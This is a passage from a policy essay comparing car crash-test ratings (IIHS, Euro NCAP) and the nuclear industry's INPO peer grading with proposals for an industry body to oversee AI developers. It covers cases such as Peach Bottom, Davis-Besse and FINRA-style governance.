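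Schumacher and colleagues tried to exclude the effects of other improvements by leaving out cars without airbags and, once federal rules covered those features, cars without side airbags or electronic stability control. They acknowledge that government ratings and standards may still account for some of the gains. But the tests probably encouraged manufacturers to fit side airbags, and the estimate doesn't count the lives this saved. Even if the tests caused only a quarter of the improvement, they would have saved about 12,000 lives.

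Schumacher and colleagues value the lives saved at $538 billion, almost 900 times the $600 million that insurers contributed to IIHS and its sister institute. That ratio overstates the benefits relative to the costs because it leaves out what manufacturers and buyers paid for stronger cars.

A good rating also doesn't make a small car as safe as a large one. The original frontal test simulates a crash with a similar vehicle, but small cars often collide with heavier ones. IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* also emphasises how much death rates depend on the way people drive.

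### The side that IIHS didn't test

The small-overlap test provides more direct evidence that ratings change designs, and also shows how narrowly manufacturers can respond. By 2012 almost every car had a good rating in the moderate-overlap test, in which 40% of the car's width hits the barrier. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that still killed or seriously injured drivers of those cars involved only a front corner, so IIHS added a test with a 25% overlap. This test is harder because the barrier misses most of the structure that normally absorbs a frontal impact.

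When IIHS began its small overlap test, about 10% of the vehicles tested were rated good and 40% were rated poor. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers had since changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. Manufacturers commonly strengthened the cabin by using different materials or adding a few millimetres of thickness.

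The test struck only the driver's side. In 2016 IIHS tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had good driver's-side ratings.

| Small SUV | Provisional passenger-side rating | Difference from the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Small enough to be normal variation |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Structure equally strong, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags |
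| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Small enough to be normal variation |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Cabin gave way substantially more |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | Up to 10 inches more intrusion; the door-hinge pillar tore off |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Cabin gave way substantially more |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | Up to 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

Only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides when engineers removed the bumper covers. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, so an inspection without a crash would have missed their weakness. Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers* reproduces Mazda's reply that the steering column and pedals make any car somewhat asymmetrical. IIHS agrees and thinks this could explain small differences, but it suspects that the larger ones in the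 CX-5 and the Forester came from reinforcing only the driver's side.

Drivers did become safer, so this wasn't quite gaming. IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models quickly. But a buyer who saw a good rating had no way to know that it covered only one front seat. More than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

Having more than one tester can help with this problem. The CR-V and the RAV4 both did well when IIHS ran the older moderate-overlap test on the passenger's side. Many models are sold in countries that drive on the left, where testers strike the other side. No other organisation ran the small-overlap test, so manufacturers didn't have the same reason to strengthen both sides against it.

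IIHS said in 2016 that it might start rating the passenger's side, and did so the next year. In the first group, ten of 13 midsize cars were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). None was rated marginal or poor for structure, and many had new passenger airbags that seemed to suit the test. These were different models from the seven SUVs, so the two sets of results don't measure improvement exactly. In a later round, five of seven small SUVs were rated good (Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*). By 2023 virtually every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

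IIHS began requiring an acceptable passenger-side rating for its top award in 2018 and for its lower award in 2019. To rate more cars in time, it let manufacturers submit video and data from their own tests if they followed its procedure, and it ran occasional audit tests. AI companies' survey answers are harder to trust because they rarely come from a standard test that someone else can repeat.

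The passenger-side test has so far saved relatively few lives. Schumacher and colleagues estimate that it has saved about 185, compared with almost 3,600 for the driver-side test. The passenger-side test is newer, and the passenger seat is often empty. The death rate among belted people in the front seats was only 3% lower in good-rated vehicles than in others, though that figure includes drivers as well as passengers.

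### When most cars get the top grade

A rating becomes less useful once most cars score well. In 2025 Euro NCAP assessed a record 108 cars, and 98% earned at least four stars, according to FIA Region I's *InReview 2025* (2026). A buyer can't use such a grade to choose between most cars, and a manufacturer that already has it gains nothing from improving further.

Yet the remaining differences can matter a great deal. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests and real-world driver death risk* examined the measurements behind the side rating. For most of them, at least 75% of the vehicles were within the limit for a good rating, but better results were still associated with fewer driver deaths. The paper suggests requiring stronger performance.

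IIHS has replaced or dropped tests that nearly every car passes. It introduced a more severe side test in 2021. In 2022 it added back-seat protection to the moderate-overlap test and dropped its roof-strength test. Kelley Blue Book's *45 vehicles win top IIHS safety award* explains that IIHS can change its criteria more easily than the government's testing programme, which must follow a long process that includes input from industry.

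Autobody News' *Tougher IIHS Criteria Slash 2025 Safety Award Winners* (2025) reports that the number of award winners fell from 71 to 48 when back-seat protection became a requirement. A year later, at the same point in the season, the number had recovered to 63, although IIHS had raised the requirements again (IIHS, 2026). No minivan qualified, mostly because of poor back-seat protection. Some manufacturers fixed a weakness without waiting for a new model. Hyundai, for example, changed the rear seat-belt buckles on the Palisade in November 2025, and only vehicles built after that qualify for the top IIHS award.

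Euro NCAP raises its standards on a schedule. When it announced the 2026 rules, Euro NCAP (2025) said it would update its tests every three years. The 2026 rules also become stricter in stages. A five-star rating requires a Safe Driving score of 60% in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 80% after that. It also requires a Crash Avoidance score of 70% in 2026 and 80% from 2027.

The table gives the first results under these rules, from July and from September (Euro NCAP, 2026). The last column applies the full 80% standard and the corresponding lower standards to the same scores.

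| Car | Safe Driving | Crash Avoidance | Crash Protection | Post-Crash Safety | Stars in 2026 | Stars at the full standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeekr 7GT | 79% | 89% | 93% | 95% | 5 | 5 |
| BMW iX3 | 73% | 83% | 86% | 95% | 5 | 4 |
| Geely E2 | 79% | 72% | 86% | 95% | 5 | 4 |
| Leapmotor B05 | 66% | 77% | 92% | 89% | 5 | 4 |
| Aion UT | 66% | 74% | 91% | 88% | 5 | 4 |
| Cupra Raval with optional Safety Pack | 72% | 77% | 91% | 95% | 5 | 4 |
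| Cupra Raval as standard | 58% | 66% | 91% | 95% | 4 | 3 |

Only the Zeekr would keep five stars, and it would need a spare point from Crash Avoidance. In November, nine of another ten cars earned five stars (Hesse 2026, *Euro NCAP 2026*). Five-star ratings are thus common again within months of the overhaul, but this time manufacturers already know how much better they must do by 2028.

### Objections about cost and notice

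The heads of Citroën and Dacia argue that Euro NCAP demands more than buyers of cheap cars want to pay for. In Autocar's *Euro NCAP standards threatening small, affordable cars*, Dacia's Denis Le Vot said the company, whose £18,000 Duster had a three-star rating, was "not chasing the stars". Thierry Koskas of Citroën saw no need to go beyond the law. The previous C3 was no less safe than when it had four stars, but he complained that the standards change so fast that it would now get none.

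Richard Billyeald, a Euro NCAP board member, replied that the law has to set a low bar and that the ratings exist to push beyond it. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, disputes the claim about cost. Its *Why we must not roll back life-saving vehicle standards on small cars* notes that small-car prices in Europe have risen 34% since 2018, but attributes the rise to chip shortages, inflation and electrification as well as safety rules, so the figure doesn't show how much the safety equipment costs. In the United States, more than a dozen winners of the top IIHS award start below $30,000, which suggests that a car needn't be a luxury to earn a high rating.

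To accommodate manufacturers, Euro NCAP phases in the new thresholds and publishes a second rating for cars with an optional safety pack, as it did for the Raval. Manufacturers must sell enough of these packs to qualify for the second rating, and must eventually make the features standard. IIHS is stricter about optional equipment, and from 2026 gives its awards only to models with qualifying automatic braking as standard.

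Koskas's complaint about the C3 partly concerns what a star means. According to The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*, stars from different years aren't comparable, and a rating normally stays valid for six or seven years, so a buyer has to check the year of the test as well as the number of stars.

Koskas's objection that drivers may turn off annoying warning systems is harder to answer. He turns off one in his own car on every drive, and he expects that many customers do the same. If drivers turn off a feature that earned points on a test track, it improves the car's rating without saving anyone. From 2026 Euro NCAP also judges these systems during ordinary driving, and it can withhold a rating if drivers would find them unacceptable.

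Dacia's position shows that a company whose customers care mainly about price can ignore a voluntary rating. That may be tolerable for cars, since a three-star Duster still meets the legal minimum and does limited damage in any one crash, but a careless AI developer could do far more harm.

### Why cars are easier to rate than AI models

Crash testers can set the speed, angle and overlap of a collision and repeat it almost exactly. They also know a lot about injuries. The US government records every fatal crash on public roads, so researchers can see which kinds of crashes still kill people, design tests for them, and check years later whether better-rated cars have fewer deaths. AI testers could use the same approach for common harms if someone collected the data, but not for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

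Car designs change less often than AI models. The poor rating of the 1996 Chevrolet Blazer applied to models built from 1995 to 2004, according to IIHS (2026). An AI developer may replace its flagship model within months, and a small change to a model's instructions can also change how it behaves.

Every car on sale must also meet legal minimums, and the United States has had federal safety standards since 1968. Ratings can reward cars that exceed these minimums. A federal roof-strength rule published in 2009, for example, required only about enough strength for a low marginal rating from IIHS, so manufacturers still had a reason to make roofs stronger. European law has required speed-limit assistance in new types of car since 2022, and Euro NCAP now tests its accuracy on real roads. The BMW iX3's system read changes in speed-limit signs correctly 86% of the time, compared with 68% for the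 Aion UT's. AI models have few comparable legal minimums for their behavior, so a model that ranks low on a leaderboard may not be even basically safe.

Cars are losing some of these advantages as they rely more on software. In Auto Express' *Euro NCAP car crash safety ratings get major four-pronged shake-up*, Adriano Palao, who manages Euro NCAP's tests of driver assistance, said that moving a car slightly to one side or adding another vehicle to the scene had a "tremendous effect" on the systems' performance. Some manufacturers had tuned their systems to the published tests instead of real roads. Since 2026 Euro NCAP has reserved the right to vary the scenarios, for much the same reason that AI testers keep questions private and replace them.

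## Nuclear plant ratings among operators

The companies that run American nuclear plants set up a body to grade the plants' safety. Its president reveals the grades to the companies' chief executives in a private room. The grades aren't meant to be public, unlike crash-test ratings, which carmakers want to do well on because buyers can see them.

The system dates from the accident at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant where a reactor core partly melted in 1979. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards in addition to following strict government rules. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose board consists mainly of chief executives.

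### Why operators policed each other

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how the accident transformed the industry. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for the oil industry in 2011, quotes Rees's description of each company before the accident as an "island unto itself". Afterwards, the companies realised that one badly run plant could ruin them all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that the public and regulatory backlash badly damaged the whole industry's profits and slowed its expansion.

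A shared danger isn't enough to make companies careful. Suppose each of 26 companies has a 1% chance a year of an accident that would cost every one of them $1 billion, and each can halve its own chance by spending $10 million a year. Doing so saves the company only $5 million a year on average, so it has no selfish reason to pay. But it also saves each of the other 25 companies $5 million, which brings the total benefit to $130 million. Each company therefore wants the others to spend the money, and all would gain if they were all required to.

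Trout points out that operators had a financial stake in each other's safety before Three Mile Island, because the law had made them share the cost of very large accidents since 1975. Yet they created no effective body to police one another until after the accident.

The shared danger also changes how companies respond to a ranking. A nuclear operator loses when another operator does badly, so it has a reason to help the weakest plant improve, whereas a contestant in Lazear and Rosen's tournament gains when a rival does badly.

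### Inspections and grades

INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. According to the oil spill commission, it inspected all 66 US nuclear sites every two years, with teams of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. Each team spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the plant, and another week or two reviewing its findings. The teams watched operators in simulator exercises and examined maintenance, engineering, training and how staff corrected problems. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to concentrate on ticking boxes.

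INPO now also monitors plants between inspections. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (American Nuclear Society, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, describes a system that lets companies compare their own reactors with each other and with the rest of the industry.

According to a report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, the operators helped write INPO's performance objectives and then committed to meeting them. INPO doesn't limit how many plants can get the top grade, a 1. By the NRC's figures, about 40% of the grades were a 1, 40–50% were a 2, and 10–15% were a 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. The grades become a relative benchmark when the chief executives see them side by side.

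### From a private grade to the regulator

INPO can't fine a company or close a plant, so it first relies on embarrassment. At a conference each year, its president meets privately with the chief executives and tells them every site's grade (1 is the best). Attendance is mandatory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot, and those with low-rated plants usually describe how they will fix the problems. At a larger dinner, INPO names only the plants with a 1. A former chief nuclear officer compared being named to winning an Academy Award.

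The meeting also makes chief executives pay attention to their reactors. Michael Morris, the chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal that he always knew what was happening at the company's two reactors but was less sure about two of its coal units.

A weak plant then gets closer attention from INPO, and other companies may lend it experienced staff. Its operator also pays more for insurance, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the operators' jointly owned insurer for plant damage and power interruptions, charges less for sites with top grades. No company had left INPO by 2011. One that did would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and might lose its coverage.

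If these pressures fail, INPO can turn to the NRC, which has the legal power to shut a plant down. The two organisations meet four times a year, and INPO notifies the NRC of serious problems at particular plants.

### Fifteen months at Peach Bottom

The case of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric, tested all of these pressures. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent Philadelphia Electric's directors a detailed history of the case. The company's president, Austin, forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

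| Date | INPO's assessment | Response |
|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Declining performance | INPO warned the company's two most senior executives |
| December 1985 | Grade 5 | Managers were defensive; INPO sent more letters and made an extra visit |
| October 1986 | Grade 4 | The plant stayed open |
| March 1987 | – | The NRC ordered a shutdown after reports that operators slept on shift |
| September 1987 | Grade 5 | The company reorganised, but kept most of the same managers in key posts |
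| January 1988 | Critical letter to the directors | The company's president resigned in February |

INPO's inspectors recognised how badly run Peach Bottom was 15 months before the NRC closed it, but their grade didn't make Philadelphia Electric fix the problems. The grade of 5 didn't trigger a shutdown either, although the oil spill commission wrote in 2011 that such a grade does. The threat of higher insurance premiums wasn't enough to make the company act, even though it had agreed in 1984 to let the insurer NEIL see INPO's reports on its reactors.

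The commission also credits INPO's warnings with prompting the shutdown, but Pate's letter attributes it to six General Electric engineers who told the NRC what they had seen. Philadelphia Electric had hired the engineers to help make the operators more professional, and they had first complained to management without success. In the company's later interviews, witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. Philadelphia Electric at first refused to show INPO these interviews, so even INPO depended partly on the company's cooperation for information.

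After the shutdown, the company disciplined the plant's staff but apparently nobody at headquarters. Pate blamed senior management for a culture that ignored problems, and called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to send the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. Trout, citing Rees, says INPO brought down the executives of one plant's owner by leaking damaging information to the NRC. If this refers to Peach Bottom, the correspondence shows that INPO also acted openly.

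Peer pressure worked much better once the plant was closed, because Philadelphia Electric then had to satisfy the NRC before it could restart. The NRC later wrote that the company produced a comprehensive response only after "considerable prodding" from the NRC and other outside organisations.

### What improved, and how much INPO contributed

The oil spill commission reported that the nuclear industry had greatly reduced its emergency shutdowns and had cut "collective radiation accident rates" to a sixth of their 1980s level. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, describes a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

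Reliability gives companies a financial reason to follow INPO's advice. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. AI developers don't save money in this way by adding safeguards against weapons misuse.

These results don't isolate the effect of the grades. Every American company with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there is no ungraded group for comparison. INPO also supplies inspections, advice and training standards, any of which might have helped without the grades. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) attributes two decades of improvement to several causes, including the companies' own safety culture, INPO, and the NRC and its greater focus on the largest risks.

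Control rooms and training improved too. From the late 1990s, some utilities sold their reactors to companies that ran larger fleets and sold electricity at market prices, which gave the new owners another reason to avoid shutdowns. INPO probably contributed to the improvement, but nobody has shown how much of its effect came from executives seeing each other's grades.

### A hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

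In March 2002, workers found a pineapple-sized cavity in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, explains that acid leaking from cracked tubes had probably been corroding the steel for several years. The lid was six inches thick, but at the cavity only its stainless-steel lining remained, which was less than a third of an inch thick and had begun to bulge. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

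The NRC consistently assessed the plant's operator as a "good performer" while the corrosion was probably occurring, so it carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. Its inspectors at the plant saw acid deposits but didn't realise what they meant.

INPO's grades for Davis-Besse were confidential, so the case is stronger evidence against relying on reputation than against INPO's grading. But if INPO kept to a two-year schedule, its inspectors visited at least once while the cavity was growing, and the problem still went uncorrected. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* also describes how the plant, the industry and the NRC failed to learn from experience at other plants, and spreading such lessons is one of INPO's main jobs.

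The NRC may be about to take a similar risk. Camacho reports that its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh calls INPO's assessments "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Even if he is right, Peach Bottom's managers resisted INPO's warnings until the NRC acted. If the NRC cuts inspections because it trusts INPO, it may be slower to notice when a company is ignoring INPO.

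### Should the grades stay secret?

INPO shares lessons from its inspections with the rest of the industry but removes the plant's name. This may make staff more willing to admit mistakes, and it gives companies less reason to manipulate their results than English hospitals had when the government published their star ratings. The disadvantage is that people living near Peach Bottom couldn't learn from INPO that it had put the plant in its lowest category.

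Secrecy also makes the grades hard to check. In December 1993 the campaign group Public Citizen compared INPO's evaluations with the NRC's assessments of 56 facilities and reported many disparities. Concerns about the comparison led Selin, then the NRC's chairman, to respond with a review of the NRC's work at Davis-Besse. The Union of Concerned Scientists has accused INPO of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and questioned whether it can be impartial when the industry funds it.

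A body that depends on its members can also set its standards too low. People in the oil industry told the oil spill commission that safety standards from their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could easily reach. The association was also the industry's main lobbyist, and the commission advised oil companies to keep any equivalent of INPO separate from it.

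### Which conditions AI developers share

Trout argues that AI developers face a danger like the one that united nuclear operators, because a catastrophe at one company could turn the public and governments against them all. But AI developers also compete for the same customers. A business can often replace one AI model with another, whereas a household in 1979 generally couldn't respond to a nuclear accident in another state by switching electricity suppliers. In the earlier example, suppose an accident cost each competitor $1 billion through new restrictions but brought it $2 billion in business from the failed company's customers. The competitors would then have no selfish reason to prevent the accident.

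Competition would also make INPO's inspections hard to copy. Many of its inspectors work for other nuclear companies, and AI developers would be reluctant to show rivals their unreleased models and training methods. The oil spill commission reported that oil companies had similar worries about trade secrets and competition law. An AI inspection body could employ only independent inspectors, but it would have to compete with AI companies for staff. INPO matches industry salaries, and its 2010 budget was $99 million.

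INPO also developed around a small number of familiar reactor designs at fixed sites, and it has had trouble attracting newcomers with different technology. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework. AI models change much faster than reactors, and a new AI developer may likewise not feel bound by its competitors' standards.

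The largest difference is legal. A nuclear operator needs a licence, which the NRC can revoke, and Trout cites research suggesting that INPO's system depends on a constant threat of tougher regulation. AI developers in the United States face no equivalent licensing law, although minimum standards are due under the White House accord.

### Proposals for an AI equivalent

Trout wants governments to make leading AI developers buy insurance against catastrophes, in a way that encourages them to form a jointly owned insurer like NEIL. The insurer would set safety requirements and become the centre of the industry's self-regulation, and the government's approval would protect the companies from competition law when they cooperated on safety. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which didn't fund the research. Trout acknowledges that a conventional insurer already covered the operators' liability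 to the public before Three Mile Island, which is a reason for doubt.

The Frontier Model Forum is the existing body closest to INPO, but Trout thinks it has "a very long way to go" to resemble it. An article in Lawfare notes that the forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight, and that xAI is the only major developer outside it. The article proposes a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

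Google backed that idea in June 2026 with a proposal for regulating AI that adopted the FINRA structure, Lawfare reported. In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body on the same model, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. In the Cato Institute's description of such a system, accredited evaluators could test models before release, monitor them afterwards and audit companies' risk management.

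FINRA can discipline and expel its members, while INPO relies mainly on peer pressure and insurance. AI developers have weaker reasons than nuclear operators to protect each other from accidents, so FINRA's stronger powers would probably suit them better. But supervision in finance can also fail when it is voluntary. In 2004 the SEC started a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to foresee the damage from falling house prices.

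*Beyond Training* (2026), which compares four ways of governing AI, rates industry self-regulation without an independent certifier as the weakest. Three of the technical measures it examines need a trusted outsider to verify companies' claims. But the paper says an industry could do better by setting up accredited laboratories or independent auditors. INPO has its own expert staff, but its experience at Peach Bottom suggests that an AI body would also need a regulator willing to act on its findings.
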